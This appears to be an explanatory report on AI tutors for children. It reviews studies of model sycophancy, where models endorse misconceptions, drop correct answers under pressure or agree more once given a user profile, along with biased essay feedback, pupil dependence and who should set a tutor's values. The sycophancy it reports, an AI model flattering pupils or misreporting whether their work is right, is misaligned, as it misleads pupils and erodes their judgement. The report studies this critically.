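Sycophancy doesn't require memory, because a pupil can trigger it just by saying what she thinks. *Check My Work?* (2025) reports tests in which simulated students suggested answers. The accuracy of a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, shifted by up to 15% depending on whether the student mentioned the right answer or a wrong one. The larger GPT-4.1 switched to the student's suggestion on 6% of questions.

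*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested newer models in six subjects, including maths, biology and economics. An invented student stated a misconception, the model replied, and the student then pressed it to agree. The table shows how often the model's next reply endorsed or blurred the misconception.

| How the student applied pressure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
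|---|---|---|
| Used advanced jargon that didn't fit the lesson | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Cited an authority, such as class notes | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asked the tutor not to say they were wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

Both models failed about 14% of the time overall, but this figure depends heavily on who judges the replies. Kasneci and Kasneci first used the same two models as judges, and GPT-5.2 found no sycophancy in any of its own replies. The researchers then reviewed 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and labelled 520 of them sycophantic. They also found 10 failures among 98 replies that both judges had passed. If the same share of all the replies passed by both judges were failures, the true rate would be about 23%.

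However, tactful correction can look a lot like giving in. Kasneci and Kasneci accept that a tutor may reasonably soften bad news or follow a teacher's conventions. They count a reply as a failure only if it validates or substantially blurs a misconception that the tutor should have corrected.

A pupil can also talk a tutor out of a right answer. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on university problems about the forces in trusses, which are frameworks of straight bars. A simulated student presented correct work but insisted it was wrong, saying that friends, the professor and the answer key all disagreed with it. Even on problems they had solved themselves, the models rejected the student's correct work in 1.6% to 50% of cases, depending on the model.

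When the student instead presented flawed work and asked whether it was correct, every model caught at least 90% of the errors. The models therefore differed far more in how often they defended correct work than in how often they found mistakes. But Apostolakis and colleagues didn't test how the models responded when a student asked neutrally about correct work, so some models may just have been too quick to find fault. Either way, an anxious pupil who doubts a right answer could ask for reassurance and end up abandoning it.

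### The effect of a stored profile

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested whether giving a model a profile of the user makes it more sycophantic. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree with a claim it should correct or qualify. They tailored each message to one of 953 invented users and sent it to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of that user.

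Putting the profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose in all 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference. The effect was smaller when a long conversation came between the profile and the message.

Earlier conversations also affected agreement. It rose by about 2 points when the model had first seen a long personal conversation, even one from a different invented user, and fell by about 1.5 points after a long exchange of maths, science and coding questions. This is mildly reassuring about tutors that remember only schoolwork, though a real pupil's maths chats will probably include remarks about herself.

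Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern with their students' real chats. They had models respond to people who described a personal conflict and measured how often the replies avoided finding fault. Adding a memory profile increased such agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no clear difference for GPT-5.1. A tutor can therefore have a memory without becoming much more sycophantic, but a school can't assume this about a particular product.

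### How much a "yes" is worth

Suppose a child is 50% sure of her answer and asks a tutor whether it is right. A reliable tutor says "yes" to 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 200 children ask and half of them are right, the tutor says "yes" to 95 who are right and 5 who are wrong, so a child who hears "yes" can be 95% sure.

An agreeable tutor also says "yes" to 95% of right answers, but to 60% of wrong ones. Given 100 right and 100 wrong answers, it says "yes" to 95 right ones and 60 wrong ones, so an answer it approves has only a 95/155, or 61%, chance of being right. A child who can't tell the two tutors apart will be 95% sure after a "yes" from either, which is 34 percentage points too high for the agreeable tutor.

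A struggling pupil is worse off. If only 20% of her answers are right, a "yes" from the reliable tutor justifies 83% confidence, but one from the agreeable tutor justifies only 28%. Asking the agreeable tutor again doesn't help if it only repeats itself. The child who started at 50% should still be 61% sure, but she will be 99.7% sure if she assumes the tutor is reliable and treats the second "yes" as independent evidence.

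The 60% rate is invented and is far above what Kasneci and Kasneci found under pressure. The next table keeps the child at 50% and the approval of right answers at 95%, and varies only the share of wrong answers that the tutor approves.

| Wrong answers approved | Confidence that a "yes" justifies |
|---|---|
| 5% (the reliable tutor) | 95% |
| 14% (Kasneci and Kasneci's overall rate) | 87% |
| 21% (the same rate plus 7 points for a profile) | 82% |
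| 60% (the agreeable tutor) | 61% |

The third row combines results from two different tests, so it is only a rough illustration. It suggests that a profile could make a tutor's approval somewhat less informative, but not worthless.

A tutor that praises less can be more useful. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how Google researchers trained LearnLM-Tutor to resist sycophancy. It became better at spotting mistakes but slightly worse at celebrating successes. In the example above, a tutor that approved 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would fail to approve more right answers, but pupils whose answers it approved could be 90% confident that they were right.

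### What agreeable chatbots do to people's judgement

A chatbot can also give people unjustified confidence without saying anything false. In Batista and Griffiths (2026), *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, 557 adults tried to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that they were all even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence, and a chatbot supplied new numbers between rounds. Someone who guesses "going up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 will feel more certain, although those numbers fit both rules.

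When the chatbot showed random even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule, and average confidence fell by 57 points on a 100-point scale. When GPT-5.1 chose the numbers without special instructions on which to pick, only 5.9% found the rule, yet average confidence rose by 5 points. More people in the random group gave no final confidence rating, and the task is much more abstract than most homework. But a tutor that gives a pupil only examples that fit her theory could mislead her in the same way.

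An AI's agreement can also affect moral judgements. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 American adults, who considered either an imagined conflict or one from their own lives. Those who received agreeable responses rated themselves 25% to 62% more in the right than those who received critical ones. They were also 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. A warm, human-like style made no clear difference to either result.

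People also liked the agreeable AI. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, which covers two of the three experiments, participants rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher, though the researchers didn't check whether they did. In the live chats, the researchers had told the critical chatbot to treat the participant's actions as unjustified, so part of the difference may come from its hostility rather than the other chatbot's agreement.

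*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) included an ordinary chatbot for comparison and found weaker effects. About 400 adults used one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, either to discuss policy or to get feedback on emails. Participants rated the version that put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But the versions made no detectable difference to how often people changed their opinions or how good their finished emails were. Each version had only about 50 users per task, so the study could have missed modest effects.

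The closest of these experiments to tutoring is *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), in which 24 students new to machine learning each tried to fix faulty programs with help from two chatbots, one designed to support their misconceptions and the other to correct them. With the agreeable chatbot, the students corrected fewer misconceptions and got worse results. Yet 71% noticed no difference between the two, so, like the child in the worked example, they couldn't tell which chatbot's approval was worth more.

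The researchers designed one chatbot to be highly agreeable, so we can infer little about ordinary products from the size of the effect. Children might react differently, but they too are beginners in most subjects they study.

Parekh relays a Wall Street Journal report about a teenager in Maryland who complained to Google's AI about her mother's limits on screen time. The AI replied, "You are absolutely right," and called the rules "coercive control". One case can't show how often this happens or whether memory contributed to it. But a child who hears only agreement from a chatbot may take it as an outside opinion on a family dispute, even though the chatbot has heard only the child's side.

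### Different feedback on the same essay

A profile can also affect how a model judges a pupil's work. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models, including GPT-4o, for feedback on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. They submitted each essay several times, either with no information about the writer or with one fact, such as the pupil's race, gender, disability or motivation.

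| What the researchers told the model | How the feedback tended to change |
|---|---|
| English language learner | More on spelling and grammar, less on evidence and argument |
| Learning disability | More praise, simpler wording and advice to shorten sentences |
| Black | More praise and more references to personal experience |
| Hispanic | More on correct English and more references to family or culture |
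| Female | More affectionate language and more about empathy |
| Unmotivated | More enthusiasm, less detailed criticism |

The baseline was no label for the first two rows, "White" for the next two, and "male" and "motivated" for the last two. In one example, GPT-4o told a pupil labelled Asian to capitalise "I" "to show self-respect and attention to detail".

Some adaptation is sensible, since a pupil learning English may well want help with verbs. But the essays were the same, so the label alone shifted the feedback from the pupil's argument to her language. Extra praise can also do harm. A pupil who hears that her essay is powerful, but not that its second paragraph has no evidence, has less chance to improve it.

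Leaving race and gender out of a profile may reduce the problem without removing it. When Tan and colleagues gave the models only a name that Americans associate with a particular race or gender, some of the same changes appeared, but they were smaller and less consistent. The models were older than those in many current tutors. No pupils read the feedback, so its effect on pupils' writing or confidence is unknown. A pupil would find the bias hard to spot, because she sees only the feedback written for her.

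### Will children hear only their own views, or all hear the same ones?

A personalised tutor could divide children by telling each child what her family already thinks. AI tutors could also make children's opinions more alike, because millions of children may get their answers from a few companies' models.

Some evidence suggests that models echo their users' views. Jain and colleagues had students rate political explanations that models wrote with and without access to the students' chats. When a model had correctly inferred a student's views, its explanations reflected those views more, by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. This is a modest change, and the study didn't measure whether it affected anyone's opinions.

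The concern about uniformity rests mainly on how tutors work. Two pupils who use the same model get answers shaped by the same training, with many of the same patterns of wording and omission. Personalisation may not remove these. One child might hear that the generals of 1914 did their best and another that they wasted lives, while neither learns that soldiers from India and Africa fought too. The concerns about uniformity and divergence could therefore both be justified.

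Researchers could distinguish these effects by measuring how far apart pupils' opinions are, as well as the average opinion. For example, pupils could rate the fairness of a strike from 0 to 100.

| | First pupil | Second pupil | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before using a tutor | 30 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| If the tutor echoes each pupil | 20 | 80 | 50 | 60 |
| If it draws both halfway towards 60 | 45 | 65 | 55 | 20 |

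A study that reported only the average change in pupils' opinions would not show whether the tutor echoed each pupil's existing views. A better study would randomly assign classes to a tutor with memory, the same tutor without memory, or ordinary lessons. If profiles lead the tutor to echo pupils' views, their opinions should move apart most in the classes whose tutor has memory. If sharing one model makes opinions more alike, they should move closer together in both tutor groups than in ordinary lessons.

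The researchers would also need to save the tutor's answers, because a tutor without memory can still echo an opinion that a pupil has just typed, and classmates may grow more alike by talking to each other.

### Withdrawing help as skill grows

Memory could also make a pupil less reliant on her tutor. Without a record of her work, a tutor may offer the same hints again even if she solved six fraction problems alone last week. With one, it could show her a complete solution on Monday, give a single hint on Wednesday and let her work alone the following week. Teachers call this gradual withdrawal of support "fading".

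For a pupil to gain epistemic independence, the tutor would have to withdraw its feedback on whether her answers are right, as well as its hints. If she solves every fractions problem alone but still waits for the tutor to confirm each answer, she has learned fractions but not how to judge her own work. The tutor could first ask how sure she is, then have her check the answer another way before confirming it. Over several weeks, it could show her which topics she tends to be overconfident about, which a tutor without memory couldn't do.

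This works only if the profile reflects what she can do. A sycophantic tutor might accept "I get it now" and withdraw its help too early. A tutor that relied on a label such as "learning disability" might keep simplifying her work long after she was ready for something harder. Occasionally setting her problems to solve without help would give the tutor better evidence for correcting its profile.

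Companies may have little reason to build a tutor that gives less help as a pupil improves. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to make AI less agreeable because people prefer agreeable AI, and the same could apply to reducing help. A pupil who has learned to check her own fractions will open the tutor less often, and a company that measures success by how often children come back would count that as failure.

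## Do pupils come to depend on AI tutors?

In a trial at a Turkish high school, pupils with an ordinary chatbot got better marks while they had it and worse marks once it was gone. Tutors that give hints instead of answers haven't caused the same loss, but their benefits have usually been small, and many pupils hardly use them. Researchers know much less about whether tutors weaken children's judgement, because most trials measure only schoolwork.

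### Three measures of overdependence

The most direct test of overdependence is to take the tutor away and compare its users with similar pupils who never had it. Suppose the users score 80% with the tutor and 50% without it. That fall proves little by itself, because almost everyone does worse without help. But if the pupils who never had the tutor score 60%, using it has probably left the others less able to do the work alone.

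Researchers can also record how soon a pupil asks for help, and what she asks for. A pupil who works on an equation for five minutes and then asks about one step is using the tutor differently from a pupil who pastes in the whole question. But asking early isn't always a bad sign, since a beginner can waste a lot of time struggling alone.

Another measure is whether pupils can tell what they know. Suppose two pupils each get 5 out of 10 on a test, but one expected 5 and the other 8. The second pupil is more likely to stop revising too soon. A tutor could widen the gap between expected and actual scores by making practice feel easy.

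### The Turkish maths trial

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11, who would have been about 14 to 17 years old. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2025, and the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes how the trial worked.

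In autumn 2023, about fifty classes at one school had four 90-minute maths sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised on set problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The practice and the exam both counted towards pupils' grades, so pupils had a reason to try hard at each.

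The researchers randomly assigned classes to three groups, which differed only in how they practised. Some classes worked with just their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints and never the full solution.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
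|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot (GPT Base) | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Hints only (GPT Tutor) | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Each chatbot group's score is the books-only average plus the effect the researchers estimated for that group. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the books-only group in practice and 17% worse in the exam. The exam loss is about 5 marks out of 100, though it could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10. Pupils with the hints-only tutor did 127% better than the books-only group in practice, but about the same in the exam.

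Neither chatbot group judged its own learning well. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam, but they didn't think they had done worse or learned less. The hints-only tutor's restrictions prevented this loss of marks, but pupils who used it wrongly believed they had done significantly better.

The exam came straight after the practice, so the trial shows that pupils with the ordinary chatbot learned less from those sessions. It doesn't show that they lost a skill they already had, or that they were still behind a month later.

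### Why the hints-only tutor avoided the loss

The ordinary chatbot could have harmed pupils by teaching them mistakes or by letting them copy its answers. When Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of 57 practice problems, it was right 51% of the time.

Pupils seem to have copied the ordinary chatbot's solutions without reading them closely. Its reasoning errors lowered their practice scores but had no detectable effect on their scores on similar exam problems, where they should have done worse if they had learned its faulty methods. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, even though pupils who read the solutions should have found the arithmetic errors easier to catch. Pupils' messages to the chatbot also suggest copying, since most often they simply asked for the answer.

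GPT Tutor made copying much harder. Its instructions were to ask what the pupil had tried, give as little information as possible at first and add more only if the pupil still struggled. Over the four sessions, pupils sent it more messages per problem, and more of them tried an answer or asked for help with a step.

The researchers also gave GPT Tutor the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers, so the trial can't show how much of the protection came from the hints and how much from this information. The evidence of copying suggests that withholding answers mattered more.

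Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths than GPT-4 did in 2023. If copying caused the loss, greater accuracy won't remove it. Greater accuracy might make copying more tempting, because a copied answer will nearly always earn the mark.

It is less clear why pupils who scored more than twice as high in practice learned no more than those with books. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) suggest that pupils may have lost interest once they realised the tutor wouldn't give them answers. But those pupils spent 13% longer with it than other pupils spent with the ordinary chatbot. Perhaps they became good at following hints but got little practice at deciding how to start a problem, which they had to do alone in the exam.

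### Newer trials with school pupils

Oreopoulos and colleagues tested a different hint-giving tutor in March 2026. More than 6,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8 (aged about 11 to 14) in Hamilton County, Tennessee, used a maths practice platform called NUMI for one class period. About a week later, they took a short test without its help.

A random half of the pupils had an AI tutor that offered a first hint and guided them through their mistakes. The others saw a worked solution after each mistake. The researchers also required a random half of all the pupils to get three answers in a row right before moving on (a "mastery" rule).

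Among pupils without the AI tutor, the mastery rule raised the share who got three questions in a row right on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points, but it didn't improve their scores a week later. Some pupils may have got three in a row by luck or because they had seen many similar questions. An on-screen message that a pupil has mastered a topic can therefore mislead her and her teacher about what she knows.

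Pupils with the AI tutor worked more slowly, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next question right. Among pupils with the mastery rule, those with the tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher a week later on the question that matched the first exercise, though that difference could be due to chance. One of the researchers told Fasiang and Barshay, who reported on the trial, that AI "has a little bit of benefit".

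The study showed no sign of the loss seen in Turkey. But a single lesson is too short to create a habit, and the comparison group had help too, from the worked solutions.

A tutor may do more good by choosing suitable problems. The Hechinger Report, an American education news outlet, described a five-month trial by Chung and colleagues in which nearly 800 Taiwanese high-school students learned to program in Python. All had the same AI tutor, which didn't give away answers. Half worked through a fixed series of problems, while the system kept adjusting the difficulty for the other half based on their progress.

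The second group did better in the final exam. The researchers equated the difference with six to nine months of extra schooling, though Chung called that conversion "not a perfect estimate". These students also practised for about an hour per module, at least twice as long as the others, which may explain much of the gain. They were volunteers, many of them highly motivated. Everyone had the tutor, so the trial can't show whether students learned more with it than without it.

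The largest gains in these school trials come from Ghana. In *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024), some of the roughly 500 pupils spent an hour a week with Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp. They gained about 0.36 standard deviations more than the others, enough to lift an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. But they used Rori during study hall, on top of the maths lessons that both groups had, so some of the benefit may come from the extra maths practice.

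In two other trials, the AI's help reached pupils through a human tutor. In five British secondary schools, a model called LearnLM drafted messages and an expert tutor checked them before sending them. *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*, a Stanford research note, reports that these pupils solved 66% of problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for pupils with human tutors alone and 56% for those who got fixed hints. The other trial involved 1,000 American elementary pupils with online human tutors. Pupils whose tutors received suggestions from an AI were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. In both trials, a person could stop the model from giving too much away, so the results provide little evidence about children who use a chatbot alone.

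### Two studies with opposite results

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies by Jing Liu of the University of Maryland and his colleagues. One followed 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona who had access to Goblins, a maths website with an AI tutor that can talk and draw. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. But nobody randomly assigned pupils to use it more, so the regular users may simply have been keener on maths.

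The other study, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial with adults. It included 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors, and half of the instructors added an AI assistant to their courses. When classes taking the same course were compared, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and students' activity on the course website by 0.90 standard deviations.

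These effects are very large for a tool that few students used. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those did so only once. If the assistant harmed only the students who used it, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations to lower the average by 0.37 standard deviations (0.37 divided by 0.15). A drop that large would move a typical student nearly to the bottom of a class of 150.

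So the students' use of the assistant can't plausibly explain the whole drop. Just knowing that help was available might have led some students to do less, and the instructors may also have differed in how they graded or how much they used the course website. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards answers instead of supplying them. The trial is therefore poor evidence about tutoring, even for adults.

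In another experiment with adults, Fischer, Rau and Rilke had 334 university students prepare for a test, some with only a textbook and some with an AI tutor as well. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who had unlimited access from the start scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than students who first had to read alone. This counts against the idea that making learners wait for help always benefits them. It doesn't contradict the Turkish result, because the experiment restricted when students got help, not whether the tutor gave them answers.

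### Pupils who barely use their tutors

Many pupils rely on AI tutors too little. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The pupils were in grades 6 to 8 and had fallen behind in maths. Those in randomly chosen grades spent their daily remedial sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, while the other grades kept their usual remedial lessons.

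Over a school year, the pupils assigned to Khan Academy gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Barshay (2026) reports in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that Khanmigo, the AI tutor, added nothing to what Khan Academy practice achieves alone. That is plausible, but the trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the researchers compared their results with estimates from earlier studies of the platform.

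They also examined the second-year records of 563 pupils. Although 96% had messaged Khanmigo at least once, the typical pupil did so on only a third of the days she practised. She messaged it in only 17% of the exercises where she made a mistake, though a tutor should be most useful then.

| What pupils sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of its questions | 39.4% |
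| A click on a suggested request for help | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A minimal reply such as "idk", or a demand for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

Khanmigo's questions often call for a bare answer, so a pupil who gives one isn't necessarily being lazy. But some pupils clearly wanted the tutor to finish the problem for them. After getting a problem wrong, one pupil told it to just give the answer, saying there was no point in trying again.

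In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor's chat open automatically, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils used it. The effort of opening the chat therefore doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to using it. Some pupils may have ignored the tutor because they preferred to work things out, and others because they had given up. Researchers can't tell these pupils apart by counting messages, so rarely asking for help isn't proof of independence.

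Younger children may use tutors even less. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) ran two trials of an AI reading tutor with 355 American children in grades 1 to 5, roughly ages 6 to 11. Among those meant to use it on their own, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never did. Average use was about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second, although the provider recommended 30.

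Encouragement from a human helper raised the children's time on the tutor by only one minute a week in the first district and about four in the second, and their reading scores didn't improve. The children who used the tutor also tended to be the stronger pupils, so the weaker ones, who most needed the practice, got less of it. Goblins was used more widely, with half of the pupils given it solving at least two problems a week, but only 6% used it for half an hour a week.

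A child is unlikely to become dependent on a tutor that she opens for two minutes a week. But children who rarely use school tutors may still rely on other AI, since most American teenagers who use AI for schoolwork turn to general chatbots. A pupil who ignores questions from a school tutor such as Khanmigo may later paste similar problems into ChatGPT. If pupils in both groups of a trial do this, comparing the groups shows the effect of adding the tutor, but not the overall effect of AI on their learning.

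### How little causal evidence there is

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 800 papers that Stanford University had collected by October 2025. Only 20 gave strong evidence that an AI tool had caused an effect, and none of those 20 was a high-quality study of pupils in American schools. Much of the research involved people over 18, and some experiments lasted 20 minutes.

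Across the 20 studies, AI usually improved students' work while they had access to it, but results were mixed when they had to work without it. Fesler and colleagues see more promise in tools that guide pupils through the steps than in general chatbots. They left out older tutoring programs that don't use language models, so the shortage of evidence applies to current AI, not to computer tutoring in general.

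The Tennessee trials have filled part of the gap since then. Eedi's *Announcing the first US RCT of our constrained AI Tutor with Accelerate* (2026) describes plans for a year-long trial of the company's maths tutor in two American school districts, so more results should follow. Primary-school children remain the least studied. The reading trials included them, but the children used the tutor too little for the trials to show the effects of regular use.

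### Losing a skill or losing independent judgement

A maths exam can show whether pupils have lost a school skill, such as finding the equation of a line, but not whether they have lost independent judgement, such as the habit of checking what a tutor says.

The Turkish trial came closest to measuring both, because it compared pupils' beliefs about their learning with their results. Pupils copied from a chatbot that was right 51% of the time, but this doesn't necessarily show poor judgement. Practice counted towards their grades, and pupils with only books scored 28%, so someone who just wanted marks could have had good reason to copy the chatbot's answers without particularly trusting it.

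Reasoning tests measure something a little closer to judgement than maths exams do. *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students' Higher-Order Thinking?* (2025) combined 29 experiments and found an average improvement of about 0.61 standard deviations. Students who were good at managing their own learning gained 0.86, compared with 0.28 for those who weren't, so students who most need help directing their own work may benefit least. However, these tests measure how well students reason when asked to, which doesn't establish whether they question a chatbot's answers unprompted.

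Researchers could measure that habit by randomly giving some classes a tutor for a school year and then taking it away. They could then show every pupil ten claims about an unfamiliar topic, three of them false, and let them consult a book, a website or a teacher. The researchers would record which claims pupils checked, which sources they used and how sure they were of their final answers. If pupils who had used the tutor checked less than the other pupils, or were more often sure that false claims were true, that would be evidence that they had become less independent, even if their maths marks had gone up.

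## Who should decide which values a tutor conveys to a child?

Even a tutor that doesn't weaken a pupil's judgement reflects somebody's idea of what is good, fair or important. Philosophers disagree about whether the child, the parents or the state should have the main say in choosing these values. In practice, AI companies and the operators who write a tutor's instructions make most of the choices. Official rules mainly protect children from harm and manipulation, and leave open which moral or political views a tutor may convey.

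### Why a tutor can't stay silent on values

Suppose the ten-year-old who asked about the First World War learns that her great-great-grandfather went to prison in 1916 for refusing to fight. She asks an AI tutor whether he was wrong. The tutor could call him brave or selfish, explain what each side thought, or decline to discuss it. Declining may not be neutral, because if the tutor has just explained why other men volunteered, she may conclude that her ancestor did something shameful.

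Explaining both sides of a moral question also involves judging that the question is open. Few people would want a tutor to treat the morality of slavery as open, so somebody has to make a moral decision about which questions are settled.

A tutor also conveys values when it responds to behaviour. If a pupil types that a classmate is too stupid to be in her group, the tutor can object, ignore the insult or end the conversation. Ignoring it suggests that such remarks are acceptable. Even a tutor that teaches only maths has to praise something, such as speed, care or persistence.

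Developers accept that they can't avoid such choices. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls deciding what "helpful and safe" means "inherently value-laden". Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, concede that their approach to ethics is "not fully neutral".

A tutor can still avoid preaching by conveying fewer values and presenting them as views that a pupil may question rather than as facts.

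### The child's right to an open future

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust. A child is too young to choose a religion or a career, but adults can violate her right to choose later by closing off her options now. Feinberg discussed a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade. Leaving school early may suit a life of farming in the community, but makes becoming a doctor harder.

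On this view, a tutor should help the girl understand ways of life beyond her family's. If her parents are pacifists, it should make sure she learns why many people thought the war was worth fighting, and if they are soldiers, why some men refused to fight.

The philosopher Claudia Mills objected that no upbringing can keep every option open. A child can't spend the same hours on both the violin and swimming, and a child who grows up in a faith learns things about it that she couldn't learn from a survey of world religions. If a tutor answered every question about how to live by listing options, it might teach a child that none of them deserves commitment.

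Defenders can reply that a child only needs enough options. That gives up part of Feinberg's claim, because he wrote of keeping as many opportunities open as possible, but it keeps the more important part. The girl's parents may raise her as a pacifist, provided that she also gains the knowledge and skills to change her mind.

### Parents' authority over upbringing

Parents know their child better than a school or company does, and they live with the results of how they raise her. The political theorist William Galston argues that people need considerable freedom to live by their deepest convictions, and for many people that includes passing those convictions on to their children. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives parents a "prior right" to choose the kind of education their children receive.

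In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the US Supreme Court strengthened parents' right to withdraw their children from lessons on religious grounds. It ruled that a Maryland school district had to let parents with religious objections take their children out of lessons using storybooks with LGBTQ characters while their lawsuit continued. Parents would find this right hard to use with an AI tutor, because a school can tell them in advance which books a class will read but not how the tutor will answer questions that pupils haven't asked yet.

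Parents may not know that their child has an AI tutor. In April 2026, a British member of parliament asked whether the government was making sure that parents consented before primary pupils could use AI features in school platforms. Answering as an education minister, Bailey (2026) said in *Primary Education* that any use of AI by pupils should be "carefully considered and assessed", and referred to the government's product standards.

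However, some parents teach contempt for other people or hide facts that their children need. A teenager who asks a tutor whether her father is allowed to hit her needs a truthful answer even if he would object. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argue in *Family Values* (2014) that parents' rights rest on the value of close family relationships, which don't require control over everything a child learns.

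Supporters of parental authority can accept limits on it in cases of abuse and still ask why anyone else should take over the rest of a child's moral upbringing. This is a strong objection to giving that role to a technology company that has never met the child, but a weaker one to giving it to a teacher who knows her and is accountable to the public.

### The state's claim to teach civic values

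The political theorist Amy Gutmann argued in *Democratic Education* (1987) that the public should share authority over education with parents and teachers, because a democracy needs citizens who can take part in it. But she held that a government may not use schools to stop children from considering rival ways of life, and that it may not deny any group of children an education.

In England, schools must promote what the government calls fundamental British values, which are democracy, the rule of law, individual liberty, and mutual respect and tolerance. A tutor that followed this policy could tell the girl that her ancestor deserved a fair hearing and respect for his beliefs, but leave open whether he was right to refuse.

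The philosopher John Stuart Mill warned in 1859 that state education was "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another". A national AI tutor would give that warning more force. Teachers interpret a curriculum in different ways, and a pupil has many teachers over the years. A ministry that controls a tutor's instructions could change overnight what the tutor tells every pupil.

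Supporters of the state's role reply that voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. This argument is strongest where elections are fair and citizens can see what schools teach, and it is weak if the government keeps its instructions to the tutor secret.

### Teaching reasoning and leaving the verdict to the child

Another proposal is that a tutor should help the girl reason and let her reach her own verdict. It could ask what her ancestor owed the men who did fight, and whether she would make the same judgment of a German who refused.

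A tutor that treated every moral question this way would mislead children. A pupil who asks whether slavery was wrong and gets a balanced list of arguments will underestimate the case against it. The philosopher Robert Dearden proposed treating a question as controversial only if people can reasonably hold opposing views on it, and Michael Hand has since defended a similar rule. Under such a rule, a tutor could say that slavery was wrong and explain why, but leave open the question of refusing to fight.

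Somebody still has to apply the rule, and a developer in California might do so differently from a ministry in Cairo. The emphasis on individual judgement isn't neutral either. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out in a piece on Anthropic's constitution that many ethical traditions put family, community or collective harmony before individual autonomy.

A tutor can partly answer that objection by teaching a child to reason about her duties to her family without encouraging her to reject them. But if it ends every discussion by asking what she thinks, it still suggests that her own opinion matters most.

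The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child divides authority among children, parents and the state. Under it, children have freedom of thought, and parents may guide them in a way that fits their growing abilities. Education should develop respect for the child's parents, for the values of her country and for other civilisations. This suggests that a tutor should usually leave a six-year-old's moral upbringing to the adults around her, but give a sixteen-year-old more room to explore views that those adults reject. The Convention doesn't settle what the tutor should do when parents and the state disagree.

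### Where teaching becomes indoctrination

Adults have to teach young children some values before the children can follow the arguments for them. A parent who stops a three-year-old from hitting isn't indoctrinating her. Philosophers have tried to define indoctrination by the teacher's intention, the content taught, the teaching method or the result. On one influential view, which Harvey Siegel and Hand have defended in different forms, someone indoctrinates a child if they teach her to hold a belief without regard to evidence or argument.

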